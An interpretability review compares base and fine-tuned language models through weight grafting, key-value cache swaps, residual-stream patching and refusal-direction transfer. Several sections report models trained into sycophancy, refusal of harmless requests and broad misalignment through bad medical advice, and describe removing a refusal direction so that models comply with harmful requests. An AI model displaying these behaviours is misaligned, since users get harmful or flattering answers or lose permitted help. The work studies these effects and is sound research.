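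Using fine-tuned weights at only one position was sometimes enough. With them only at the last token, Gemma reached 53 percent, against 100 percent for the fully fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned weights at the last token must have retrieved those facts, because the base model, which had not learned about the film, processed the actor's name. With fine-tuned weights only at the name, GPT-2 XL reached 28 percent, so the base model's weights can sometimes read out a fact that the fine-tuned weights have attached to a name. Fine-tuning Gemma on Wikipedia articles about recent films produced the same pattern, though each position alone was less effective.

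These percentages are generous, because an answer counted as right if the correct token was among the five most probable. The paper prints five randomly chosen predictions from Gemma with fine-tuned weights only at the last token. Four count as right, but the correct name is the top prediction in only one. In another, the model gives "John" a probability of 0.90 and the correct "Uta" 0.008. The last-token weights evidently contain information about the fact, but often not enough to make the correct name the top prediction.

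The researchers used a known weakness of language models to find which components retrieve the fact at the last token. A model that learns "A starred with B" usually does not learn "B starred with A". They trained one model on both orders and another on only one, so that the second model learned the format of the task but not the facts in the test. They then moved weights from the first model into the second at the last token. Moving only the attention output matrices and the MLPs worked nearly as well as moving the MLPs and all the attention weights. Leaving out the output matrices reduced accuracy by 29 percent in Gemma and 41 percent in Llama. Most of the effect came from the last quarter of the layers.

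Using a recipient that has already learned the format also reduces the problem of changed inputs, because the moved weights probably receive inputs close to those they had in training. When the recipient was the original base model, Nief and colleagues also gave it attention weights from a model trained on the same format with different facts. When they used those attention weights at both the actor's name and the last token, accuracy reached 63 percent in Gemma and 34 percent in Llama.

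They found sources late in the network, whereas Sun and colleagues found them early. The studies need not conflict, because learning a film's cast is quite different from learning to obey an instruction. But the late sources suggest that fine-tuning does not always write its changes into early layers.

In token-level swaps, some mixtures of weights made the models put most of their probability on common words such as "the", possibly because the mixed features left them uncertain. A low score may therefore reflect a mixture that works badly rather than a missing fact.

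### What would settle the case of the Value Fetchers

For the Value Fetchers, the two candidate sources are the heads' own weights and the positional information that reaches them from the Position Transmitters.

An experimenter could separate the two by recording the residual stream that reaches each Value Fetcher in Llama and in Goat, at every token position. They would then compute the heads' outputs for each combination of inputs and weights, copy those outputs into Llama, and measure accuracy on the box task:

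| | Llama's weights in the heads | Goat's weights in the heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's inputs | 0.66 | Unknown |
| Goat's inputs | Unknown | About 0.82 |

Llama's ordinary accuracy is about 0.66, and the original patch raised it to about 0.82. If Goat's weights with Llama's inputs gave about 0.82, and Llama's weights with Goat's inputs stayed near 0.66, the improvement would come from the heads' own weights. The reverse result would mean that it came from earlier components. If both combinations stayed near 0.66, the new weights and the new inputs would work only together. If both came close to 0.82, either change would be enough by itself.

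The swap should include the key and value matrices, which Weight Patching leaves out. Llama-7B does not share them between heads, so there is no technical reason to omit them. The swapped matrices also have to be used at every token, because the heads read from the object's position as well as the last one.

The gain from patching the Position Transmitters suggests that later components improved partly because their inputs did. The Position Transmitters' own inputs may also have improved. If better Position Detectors were the main cause, copying their outputs should have helped too, unless Llama's Position Transmitters couldn't use them. Prakash and colleagues report no comparable gain. My best guess is that at least part of the change is in the Position Transmitters' own weights, or in other components that act on the last token before them. Moving the Position Transmitters' weights from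 Goat into Llama would test this directly.

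## Why the two patching directions can disagree

Prakash and colleagues copied activations only into Llama-7B, so they could not tell whether Goat depends on the same activations. Other researchers have patched in both directions, and the two results sometimes differ.

### Two components joined by AND or OR

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the disagreement with a small circuit, and their argument carries over from two prompts to two checkpoints. Suppose fine-tuning changed the outputs of two components, A and B, that work in parallel. The behaviour may need both changes (AND), or either change may be enough (OR). Four runs are possible:

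| A's output | B's output | How to get this run | Behaviour under AND | Behaviour under OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | Run the base model unpatched | Absent | Absent |
| Fine-tuned | Base | Fine-tuned-to-base patch of A | Absent | Present |
| Base | Fine-tuned | Base-to-fine-tuned patch of A | Absent | Present |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | Run the fine-tuned model unpatched | Present | Present |

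If the behaviour requires the fine-tuned versions of both A and another component (AND), copying the fine-tuned A into the base model has no effect, while copying the base model's A into the fine-tuned model removes the behaviour. If either component is enough (OR), the first patch produces the whole behaviour and the second changes nothing.

The base-to-fine-tuned patch of A leaves B as the only component with a fine-tuned output, so its result depends on whether B is enough without A. If the behaviour survives, something other than A can produce it, but A may be able to produce it too. Only the patch in the other direction can test that. Together, the two patches allow four verdicts:

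| Fine-tuned-to-base patch of A | Base-to-fine-tuned patch of A | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the behaviour | Removes it | A carries the change |
| Produces the behaviour | Leaves it intact | A is enough, but so is something else (OR) |
| Has no effect | Removes it | A works only together with something else (AND) |
| Has no effect | Leaves it intact | The change takes effect elsewhere |

An experimenter who patches one component at a time will therefore miss both A and B when patching into the base model if the improvement needs both (an AND), and when patching into the fine-tuned model if either is enough (an OR). Patching A and B together would reveal them in either case, but a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs of heads to try.

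*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the disagreement to classify connections within a single model. It adds a third type, ADDER, in which the contributions sum. Noising, the counterpart of the base-to-fine-tuned patch, finds all parts of AND and ADDER connections, while denoising, the counterpart of the fine-tuned-to-base patch, finds all parts of OR and ADDER connections. A connection that appears only under noising is an AND, one that appears only under denoising is an OR, and one that appears under both is an ADDER. In the paper's experiments, ORs typically linked backup routes for the same function, while ANDs often linked routes for different functions that the task required. The classification works only if both searches are equally strict. Otherwise, some ADDER connections appear in only one search and are mislabeled as AND or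 OR.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified model in which several carriers feed one decision. The effect of patching a carrier depends on how much its activation differs between two inputs, whereas the effect of ablating it depends on how much it contributes to the decision on one of them. Neither quantity limits the other. If each of ten carriers differs enough to flip the decision, patching any one will flip it, but ablating any one leaves the other nine in place.

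Accuracy can make an additive effect look like an AND or an OR. Suppose A and B each add 3 to the logit difference. If the base model starts at −4, one change brings it to −1 and both bring it to +2, so the answer is right only with both. If it starts at −2, one change is already enough. In logits, each component accounts for half of the gain in both directions and in both cases. Before concluding that two components depend on each other, an experimenter should check whether the disagreement persists on a continuous measure. (Zhou (2026) tests for such dependence directly by crossing the earlier layers of each checkpoint with the late layers of the other.)

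Real models contain both patterns. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, some film facts needed fine-tuned weights at both the actor's name and the last token, while others needed them at only one of these positions. Returning the last token to the base model's weights reduced performance to near zero in three of the four models, but GPT-2 XL did much better, evidently because it had another route to some of the facts.

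### Exchanging the key-value cache

Loos and Eberle patched key-value caches, the only route from earlier tokens to later ones, in both directions between the base and fine-tuned models. Swapping the caches separates changes in how the model processes the text it has already read from changes in how it chooses the next token. Fine-tuning could change an answer in either way. In the two-component picture, A is the cache and B is the set of weights the model uses while writing.

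The three base models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, already followed instructions, so the experiment concerns further training of an assistant. Loos and Eberle trained a separate LoRA of each model for each of 12 tasks, which fall into three groups:

- Conventions: always answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when the prompt asks for only the final number.
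- Dispositions: sycophancy, measured as agreement with a user's false claims, and three kinds of misalignment. The misaligned models learned from bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, and the test was whether they gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.
- Capabilities: turning shipping records into JSON (a structured data format) in a particular house style, parsing requests into trees of labels, and writing Georgian and Hungarian words in phonetic symbols.

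They also varied how much of the cache came from the donor:

1. All prompt tokens except the last. The recipient processes the last one itself.
2. The whole prompt.
3. The prompt and the answer. The donor also processes each token the recipient writes, and its keys and values replace the recipient's before the next step.

In every case, the recipient's weights generate the answer. Each task had 43 to 150 test prompts, and the models answered each prompt 20 times. A language model judged the four dispositions, and a program scored the other eight tasks.

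The base model generally followed the fine-tuned model's conventions when given that model's cache. In runs with Qwen2.5 at various learning rates, the base model answered in German 78 to 97 percent of the time when it had the fine-tuned model's cache for all prompt tokens except the last. The main exception was writing in lowercase, which the Qwen2.5 base model did only about 48 percent of the time.

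Dispositions also transferred substantially when the patch covered at least the whole prompt. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers 7.2 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the base model. Given the fine-tuned model's cache for both prompt and answer, the base model gave misaligned answers 4.8 percent of the time, a recovery score of 0.67.

Capabilities mostly did not transfer to the base model. Even when the fine-tuned model had been trained at ten times the usual learning rate, patching its cache into the base model produced no correct JSON records or parses, and phonetic transcription transferred only partly.

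The reverse patch usually gave the matching result. With the base model's cache, the fine-tuned models mostly lost their conventions and dispositions but kept most of their capabilities. Loos and Eberle summarise the two directions in a four-way table:

| | Fine-tuned model relies on its cache | Fine-tuned model does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Cache is enough in the base model | German, lowercase, refusal, misalignment, sycophancy, and step-by-step reasoning on Qwen | Step-by-step reasoning on Llama |
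| Cache is not enough | Misalignment on Qwen when the patch leaves out the last prompt token | JSON, parsing, Georgian and Hungarian transcription |

Most tasks are in the top left or bottom right cell, where the two directions agree. The misalignment result in the bottom left is an AND, and the part missing from the patch was the fine-tuned model's processing of the last prompt token. If the base model processed that token itself, the fine-tuned cache for the earlier tokens had little effect. If the fine-tuned model instead processed it using the base model's cache for the earlier tokens, the misalignment disappeared. Once the patch included the last token, misalignment moved to the top left cell. Such a verdict therefore applies only to the positions patched.

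The OR in the top right is less convincing. Llama already reasoned step by step fairly often before fine-tuning, so some of the behaviour that remained after the reverse patch may not have come from fine-tuning.

The bottom right cell also needs a qualification. When the base model's cache covered the answer as well as the prompt, the fine-tuned models did much worse at JSON and parsing. By the scores alone, these tasks would count as ANDs. But in parsing, 17 percent of Qwen2.5's answers, 34 percent of Llama's and 41 percent of Qwen3.5's ended in loops that repeated the same label or closing bracket. This breakdown is poor evidence that the fine-tuned model needs specific information from its own cache, because the mixture of the two models may simply be incoherent. Loops were rare in the other tasks, and where a language model judged coherence, it rated patched answers about as coherent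 as unpatched ones.

The split between conventions and capabilities is plausible because the base models can already follow any of the conventions when explicitly instructed to. The house style for JSON and the 194 labels for parsing appeared only in the training data. Loos and Eberle suggest that the fine-tuned cache works like learned steering, which activates behaviour that the base model can already express. A cache can hold more than ordinary fine-tuning writes into it. In other work they cite, caches trained for the purpose matched the accuracy of fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

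Patching in both directions was particularly useful for studying misalignment. Loos and Eberle note that earlier misalignment studies had copied activations only from the base model into the fine-tuned one, or had worked within one model. They therefore had not tested whether fine-tuned activations could produce misalignment in the base model.

### The positions that carry the behaviour

To find which tokens matter, Loos and Eberle extended the patch one token at a time. They compared the recipient's next-token probabilities with those of both unpatched models, using the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If D_B is the average divergence from the base model and D_F the average divergence from the fine-tuned model, the score is

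s = D_B / (D_F + D_B)

A score of 0 means the recipient behaves like the base model, and a score of 1 means it behaves like the fine-tuned model. A score near 0.5 could mean either that the recipient is halfway between the two models or that it has moved far from both.

On Qwen2.5, the scores for several conventions and for two kinds of misalignment rose quickly during the system prompt, a standard text that precedes the user's message. Some jumps came at chat-template tokens, and others at the words in it that identify the model as Qwen. The user's message added little. The template tokens between that message and the answer added a moderate amount for most conventions and a large amount for the dispositions. The last prompt token mattered most, which is consistent with its effect on misalignment.

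Qwen3.5 had no system prompt, and almost all of its change in score came in the last nine template tokens. When the fine-tuned cache ended with the user's message, the base model still scored only 0.02 to 0.17 for conventions and dispositions. In the reverse direction, the fine-tuned model still scored 0.98 to 1.00 at the same point.

These tokens were identical in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning encodes the behaviour at positions that stay consistent during training. That would also explain why the behaviour appears whatever the user asks, since the template stays the same. A simple test would be to train with a varied template and see whether the effect spreads to other positions.

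### Stronger training can change the verdict

The four-way table comes from LoRA training at a single learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the weights. Loos and Eberle repeated the German task on Qwen2.5 at other rates and with full fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of answers in German when the patch covered all prompt tokens except the last:

| Training | Learning rate | Fine-tuned cache in the base model | Base cache in the fine-tuned model |
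|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.00001 | 78 to 97 | About 0 |
| LoRA | 0.0001 | 78 to 97 | 64 |
| LoRA | 0.0002 | 78 to 97 | 86 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00002 | 72 | 92 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00003 | 21 | 97 |

(The range of 78 to 97 covers all the LoRA learning rates.)

At the lowest learning rate in the table, the behaviour comes from the cache. At higher LoRA rates, either the cache or the weights alone is mostly enough to produce it, which is the OR verdict. With full fine-tuning at the highest rate, the weights produce most of the behaviour and the cache alone has much less effect. The same behaviour in the same model can therefore get three of the four verdicts, depending only on how the model was trained.

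A threshold could explain the change from the first result to the second. If the cache and the weights both push towards German, light training may make only the cache strong enough to succeed alone, while heavier training makes each strong enough. A threshold does not explain why the cache becomes less effective at the highest rates. Perhaps by then the fine-tuned model has changed so much that the base model can no longer use its keys and values.

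Full fine-tuning reached the same results as LoRA at learning rates about eight times lower. When Loos and Eberle trained complete updates to only the matrices that LoRA adapts, the results still resembled full fine-tuning. The difference therefore seems to come from LoRA's low-rank restriction, not from its choice of matrices. At a learning rate of 0.00005, between 10 and 17 percent of German answers survived the reverse patch at ranks up to 8, compared with 65 percent at rank 512.

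Qwen2.5 and Llama were also fully fine-tuned on six tasks at a learning rate of 0.00001. With the base model's cache for the prompt, these models kept 62 to 100 percent of their conventions, compared with 0 to 47 percent for the LoRA versions. However, while the fully fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers 5 to 8 percent of the time, neither hybrid exceeded 2 percent when the patch covered only the prompt. Misalignment therefore seems to require both the fine-tuned cache and the fine-tuned weights, although rates this low leave considerable uncertainty.

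The results for capabilities changed little, since the base model still produced no correct JSON with the cache of a fully fine-tuned model. The division between capabilities and conventions is therefore fairly stable when measured by what the cache can produce in the base model. The training recipe has a much larger effect on what the fine-tuned model needs.

### Agreement at one depth, disagreement at another

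Patches of the residual stream can also agree or disagree, depending on the layers they cover. Laubrock studied models that judge whether a German text was written by a human or an AI, and compared base models with versions that had undergone supervised fine-tuning. On short chat messages, this training made Apertus 1.5 8B worse and OLMo 2 7B better. The table gives d′, where a negative value means that the model tended to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts:

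| Run | Apertus | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.23 | −0.07 |
| Fine-tuned model | −0.73 | +0.38 |
| Base model with fine-tuned states after the text, layer 16 | −0.75 | +0.34 |
| Fine-tuned model with base states after the text, layer 16 | −0.27 | +0.20 |
| Fine-tuned model with its first layers from the base model (8 in Apertus, 4 in OLMo 2) | −0.27 | +0.10 |
| Base model with its first 8 layers from the fine-tuned model | −0.31 | −0.07 |
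| Base model with its first 16 layers from the fine-tuned model | −0.70 | +0.27 |

At layer 16, the two directions largely agree. Patching the fine-tuned states at the positions after the text into the base model transfers the change, and the reverse patch removes nearly all of it from Apertus and part of it from OLMo 2. Most of the difference came from the answer cue, and little came from the words of the question. The last prompt tokens were similarly important in the cache experiments.

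The two patching directions give different results for early layers. In Apertus, replacing the first 8 fine-tuned layers with base layers removed 92 percent of the change, but putting those 8 fine-tuned layers into the base model produced only 16 percent of it. The early changes were necessary but not sufficient, and most of the effect appeared only when layers 9 to 16 also came from the fine-tuned model. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. An experimenter who tested only the effect of inserting the first 8 fine-tuned layers into the base model would have concluded that the early layers hardly mattered.

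Exchanging the states of the text itself at layer 16 had almost no effect in either direction. Laubrock points out that later positions have already received information from the recipient's own text states in the layers below, and a patch at layer 16 can't undo this, so the null results don't necessarily mean that the change takes effect elsewhere. On summaries of textbook chapters, exchanging the text states in Apertus's lower layers did transfer part of the difference in both directions, but the effect disappeared from layer 14 onward. Null results in both directions at one layer are therefore weak evidence that a position is unimportant.

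### Repairing a model with 17 heads

In an exploratory experiment, patching 17 heads raised a bad-medical-advice model's safe answers from 3 to 27 out of 36, compared with 30 for its base model. The experiment also included an attempt to install the bad behaviour.

The search for the heads covered 1,008 units, made up of 784 attention heads and 224 MLP slices. It kept the 200 units whose weights had changed most and patched each on multiple-choice medical questions. It then combined the best ones, adding a unit only if it improved the set and preserved performance on unrelated science questions. All 17 selected heads were in layers 12 to 19. It is unclear how they passed the first filter, because the experimenter describes the training as changing only MLP weights. If that description is right, the effect of training appears in these heads even though their own weights never changed.

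The choice of heads mattered. In the multiple-choice screening test, the selected heads raised the margin in favour of safe answers by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 random units. But they also raised the margin on the science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random units, so some of the improvement may have been a general push towards correct answers. The written answers are more reassuring, since only one of the 36 was unsafe after the patch, compared with 29 before. After an adjustment to the search, the same procedure also raised safe answers on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for its base model.

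The experimenter concluded that this bad behaviour is easy to remove but hard to install. The evidence for the second half comes from a different intervention. The experimenter averaged the difference between the two models' internal states on medical prompts, which gave a single direction, and then added it to the base model or removed it from the fine-tuned one. A random direction of the same size served as a control for the addition:

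| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Base model with the direction added | 9 | 4 | 2 | 15 |
| Base model with a random direction added | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Fine-tuned model | 1 | 2 | 12 | 15 |
| Fine-tuned model with the direction removed | 6 | 4 | 5 | 15 |

Adding the direction lowered the multiple-choice margin from +25.1 to −0.2, while adding the random direction lowered it only to +19.9. By that measure, the direction installed the bad behaviour almost completely, but 9 of the 15 written answers were still safe, compared with 12 for the random direction.

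This doesn't establish the claimed asymmetry. Copying activations from 17 heads supplies values specific to each prompt, whereas adding a direction supplies the same vector every time, so copying may work better just because it transfers more information. A proper comparison would copy the fine-tuned model's outputs for the same 17 heads into the base model, which the experimenter did not do. The result so far shows that the fine-tuned model relies on these heads, but not whether they can produce the bad behaviour without other changes.

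Even for the single direction, the asymmetry depends on whether we count safe or unsafe answers. Removing the direction produced five more safe answers and adding it produced five fewer, so the two effects were equal in size before accounting for the random control. But removing it eliminated 7 of 12 unsafe answers, while adding it created only 2. With 15 questions, either comparison could change if the judge scored a few answers differently.

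The experimenter suggests that safe behaviour survives in the frozen weights and the LoRA only outweighs it, which would make bad behaviour easier to remove than to install. Loos and Eberle's results give some reason to doubt this. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice, and the fine-tuned model's cache transferred about two thirds of the resulting misalignment to the base model. They used a different LoRA and tested behaviour outside medicine, so the reverse head patch could still fail. But it seems too early to conclude that patching activations cannot install bad behaviour of this kind.

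### When the models represent something differently

A patch can also fail in one direction because the recipient model cannot use the donor's representation. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this in a comparison of base models with versions that had undergone post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

In one experiment on factual knowledge, Du and colleagues used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied hidden states from one checkpoint's run on the true statement into a different checkpoint's run on the false one. States from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but patching in the other direction often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge usable while developing new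 ones. If so, a failed patch into the base model does not show that the copied state lacks the relevant fact. They present these results only as heat maps, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

They also compared directions, which they calculated by subtracting one group's average hidden state from another's. The truthfulness direction separates true from false statements. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the base model's direction worked about as well as the instruct model's own. Its accuracy in classifying statements from six datasets ranged from 2.3 percentage points lower to 3.8 points higher. They also added or subtracted each direction to switch the instruct model's verdict between true and false. On a scale where 1 is a complete switch, the base model's direction scored 0.66 to 0.90 and the instruct model's own scored 0.62 to 0.88. They did not test the transfer from the post-trained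 model to the base model.

The refusal direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests, transferred much less well. Du and colleagues removed it to see whether models would stop refusing harmful requests, and added it to see whether they would start refusing harmless ones. The table shows the share of requests that each post-trained model refused:

| Post-trained model | Requests | No intervention | Its own direction | The base model's direction |
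|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful, direction removed | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless, direction added | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Harmful, direction removed | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Harmless, direction added | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | Harmful, direction removed | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | Harmless, direction added | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

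Du and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction transfers only to a limited extent from base to post-trained models. The results for Llama and Gemma support this, but in Qwen, removing the base model's direction had 89 percent of the effect of removing the post-trained model's own direction. A version of Llama with only supervised fine-tuning was also a partial exception, because adding the base model's direction made it refuse 85 percent of harmless requests, though removing that direction did not change its refusals of harmful requests.

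The base model's direction may also be a poor estimate. The base version of Llama refused only 21 percent of harmful requests, so the averages may have captured little about refusal. The base version also received a simpler prompt format than the post-trained version, and the researchers took the two directions from different token positions. The format probably doesn't explain everything, because Gemma's base model received something close to a chat template and its direction still transferred poorly.

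Earlier work successfully used refusal directions from post-trained models in base models. Refusal therefore seems to transfer better from the post-trained model to the base model, while factual knowledge seems to transfer better from the base model to the post-trained one. These experiments add or remove a fixed vector instead of replacing activations on the same input, so they cannot show whether a post-trained model needs particular activations to refuse. A direct test would exchange the two models' residual streams on identical harmful requests, in both directions and at the same layers and positions.

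## Whether a late-layer change works on the base model's earlier state

*Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) examines whether late layers changed by fine-tuning would bring the same improvement if they received the base model's earlier state, or whether their effect depends on what fine-tuning changed below them. The paper exchanges the residual streams of two checkpoints at the same layer, in both directions, and compares the two resulting hybrid runs with the unpatched models.

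### Four combinations of earlier state and late layers

Zhou cuts both models at the same boundary, roughly 60 percent of the way up the network (layer 19 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Let U_B and U_F be the residual streams that reach the boundary in the base and fine-tuned models, covering every token position, and let L_B and L_F be the layers above it. Either state can go into either set of late layers, which gives four runs. Zhou scores each run by how much it favours the fine-tuned model's next token, t⁺, over the base model's, t⁻:

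Y(U, L) = logit(t⁺) − logit(t⁻)

Replacing the base model's late layers with the fine-tuned ones has one effect on the base state and another on the fine-tuned state:

Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_F) − Y(U_B, L_B)

Δ_F = Y(U_F, L_F) − Y(U_F, L_B)

The difference between them is the upstream-dependence interaction:

C = Δ_F − Δ_B

If C is near zero, the fine-tuned late layers work about equally well on either model's earlier state. If C is positive, they work better on the fine-tuned model's earlier state.

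The two-step model, which multiplies its input first by w₁ and then by w₂, shows what a positive value can mean. Suppose fine-tuning raises w₁ from 1 to 2 and w₂ from 3 to 4:

| | Base late step (w₂ = 3) | Fine-tuned late step (w₂ = 4) | Effect of the late change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base early step (w₁ = 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned early step (w₁ = 2) | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Here C is 1, even though the late change helps in both rows. A positive C doesn't mean the late layers are useless on the base state, so an experimenter has to read C together with Δ_B.

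To choose t⁺ and t⁻, Zhou gives both models the same plain prompt and compares their most probable next tokens. As long as the tokens agree, Zhou adds the shared token to the text and compares again. At the first disagreement, the fine-tuned model's token becomes t⁺ and the base model's becomes t⁻. Both models have processed the same text up to that point, so their states line up position by position.

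Zhou computes each hybrid over the whole sequence, and the late layers compute their own keys and values from the state they receive. All four runs use the fine-tuned model's final normalisation and unembedding, so neither can contribute to C.

### The link to patching direction

The two hybrids are the results of patching the full residual stream at the boundary. A fine-tuned-to-base patch gives (U_F, L_B), and a base-to-fine-tuned patch gives (U_B, L_F). The first should raise the margin and the second should lower it:

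gain = Y(U_F, L_B) − Y(U_B, L_B)

loss = Y(U_F, L_F) − Y(U_B, L_F)

Subtracting the gain from the loss and regrouping the terms gives

loss − gain = [Y(U_F, L_F) − Y(U_F, L_B)] − [Y(U_B, L_F) − Y(U_B, L_B)] = Δ_F − Δ_B = C

In the two-step example, the gain is 6 − 3 = 3 and the loss is 8 − 4 = 4, so they again differ by 1. The two patching directions therefore agree only when C is near zero. A positive C makes the loss larger than the gain, as in the AND pattern, and a negative C makes it smaller, as in the OR pattern. Because the margin is measured in logits, this disagreement cannot come from an accuracy threshold.

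The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any measure and any boundary. On short chats, Laubrock's two patches of the first 8 layers of Apertus gave 92 and 16 percent, so C was 76 percent of the change in d′.

The same two checkpoints behaved differently on textbook summaries, where fine-tuning lowered d′ from +0.43 to −0.04. With the same boundary, combining the base model's early layers with the fine-tuned late layers gave +0.59, and the opposite hybrid gave −0.50. The fine-tuned early layers thus lowered the base model's d′ by 0.93, about twice the drop from full fine-tuning. The fine-tuned late layers raised d′ by 0.16 on the base model's early state and by 0.46 on the fine-tuned early state, so they apparently made up for part of the damage from the early layers. However, the hybrids' confidence intervals are 0.4 to 0.5 wide, and Laubrock notes that small disturbances can easily reorder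 the texts when a judgment is this close to chance.

### Seven descendants of Llama-3.1-8B

A large change in the late layers does not always depend heavily on the earlier changes that came with it. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, the late layers added 3.43 logits to the margin on mathematical prompts when run on the base model's state and 3.28 when run on OpenMath2's own. The difference, C, was −0.15, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The late layers therefore got no measurable benefit from the changes that mathematical training made to the earlier layers.

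The prompts do not explain this result, because versions of Llama trained to follow instructions had an average C of +1.67 on the same mathematical prompts.

Zhou also compared seven descendants on a common set of 1,400 prompts, which included factual questions, reasoning problems, formatting instructions and conversations. For five of them, there are separate late-layer effects on the instruction and formatting prompts:

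| Fine-tuned model | C, all prompts | Δ_B, instruction and formatting prompts | Δ_F, instruction and formatting prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 | 1.41 | 1.05 |
| Tulu, supervised stage | +0.46 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| R1-Distill | +1.39 | – | – |
| Meta's Instruct model | +1.57 | 1.02 | 2.07 |
| Hermes-3 | +1.65 | – | – |
| Tulu, preference stage | +1.73 | 1.07 | 2.20 |
| Tulu, final model | +2.20 | 1.04 | 2.41 |

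On the base model's state, the late layers of Meta's Instruct model and the last two Tulu models had almost the same effect, and OpenMath2's had a somewhat larger effect. The models differ much more in what their late layers add to their own states. Δ_F alone would make the supervised Tulu model (0.90) and OpenMath2 (1.05) look similar, although their C values have opposite signs.

R1-Distill learned from a reasoning model's worked solutions, but its C is close to that of Meta's Instruct model. The seven models also differ in their data, training objectives and amount of training, and any of these could affect C. The results therefore don't establish that mathematical training produces independent late layers and instruction training produces dependent ones.

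Further training does not always produce a large C. Zhou trained LoRAs on code and on biomedical text, which reduced the prediction loss on new text of the same kind by 4.7 and 4.8 percent. On the common prompts, C was −0.002 for code and +0.018 for biomedicine, but it reached +0.28 for the biomedical model on biomedical prompts. These controls are weaker evidence than OpenMath2 because a C near zero is informative only when Δ_B and Δ_F are large, and light training may have changed the late layers too little to have much effect.

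The same problem affects a test in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026), which crossed the supervised and final checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct to see whether they encode carries in addition differently. Each patch copied states from a problem with the opposite carry. The interaction was only −0.03 nats at layer 27 and −0.06 at layer 28. But the copied states moved the models towards the expected digit by only 0.2 to 0.4 nats in 15 pairs of problems, and they had no useful effect on 64 more carefully controlled pairs. The test found no sign that the encoding of carries had changed, but it was very unlikely to detect a change because the patches had so little effect.

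Dahiya and Blondin's (2026) study of pretraining, *Copying Before Suppression*, is a closer parallel to OpenMath2. They used sentences in which a model must name the person mentioned once, not the one mentioned twice. Early in training, Pythia models give the wrong name a higher logit. They took the weights of one attention head from the end of training and put them into the early checkpoint, where the head read that checkpoint's own state. This recovered 35 to 68 percent of the later improvement in the logit difference, depending on model size. The measurement corresponds to Δ_B for a single head, and it shows that weights from the end of training can produce much of their effect on an early checkpoint's state.

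### Five pairs of base and instruct models

To see whether the dependence is common, Zhou tested five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 600 prompts about conversation, formatting and safety. C was positive in every pair:

| Model pair | C |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.25 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +1.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.46 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +1.85 |
| Mistral-7B | +2.53 |

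On average, the instruct model's late layers added 2.44 logits on the instruct state but only 0.76 on the base state, just under a third as much. The full difference between the unpatched models was 4.99 logits. These figures imply that a fine-tuned-to-base patch at the boundary gains 2.55 logits, a recovery of 0.51, while the reverse patch loses 4.23, or 85 percent of the difference. From the first patch alone, an experimenter would conclude that the earlier layers carry half of the change, and from the second alone, that they carry nearly all of it. Both figures are correct, and they differ because about a third of the change (1.68 of 4.99 logits) appears only when the early and late changes are both present.

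The results vary somewhat between prompts, which the averages don't show. On a set with more factual and reasoning questions, the instruct late layers moved the margin by −1.18 logits on the base state, away from the instruct model's token. C was +1.81, so the same layers moved the margin by about +0.64 on the instruct state.

The interaction also affects which token is most probable. On the base state, the instruct late layers changed the most probable token in 48.6 percent of cases, but made the instruct model's top token the most probable in only 22.3 percent. On the instruct state, the figures were 52.9 and 51.3 percent. More than half of the changes on the base state therefore seem to have produced a token that was neither model's top choice. Some of these tokens may be reasonable ways to begin an answer. Others may have appeared because the late layers could not process the base state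 properly, in which case C would partly measure incompatibility. A simple rotation between the two models' coordinates does not explain any such incompatibility, since C stayed the same after Zhou corrected for one.

Zhou repeated the test at seven boundaries and found a positive C in all five pairs each time, so the result does not depend on cutting the models at 60 percent. The average C was about 1.7 to 1.8 for boundaries at 40 to 60 percent depth and fell to 0.34 when only the last layer was above the cut. But the comparison of the seven Llama descendants uses only one boundary, at layer 19. A model could have a small C there because its new early and late layers interact entirely below or entirely above that boundary.

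The choice of tokens matters more. At randomly chosen later disagreements in four of the pairs, C was about 1.0, or 56 percent of its value at the first disagreement. Scoring the same two tokens at earlier positions, before the models disagreed, gave only 3 percent of that value. The interaction is therefore real where the models choose different tokens, but its size at the first disagreement is a poor estimate for text in general.

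### The same answers, requested in two ways

The released models differ in too many ways to show what makes late layers depend on earlier ones, so Zhou trained pairs of LoRAs that differed in only one way. The base models were Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B, and the training data was short problems whose answers had to be given in plain text, JSON or XML, or spelled backwards.

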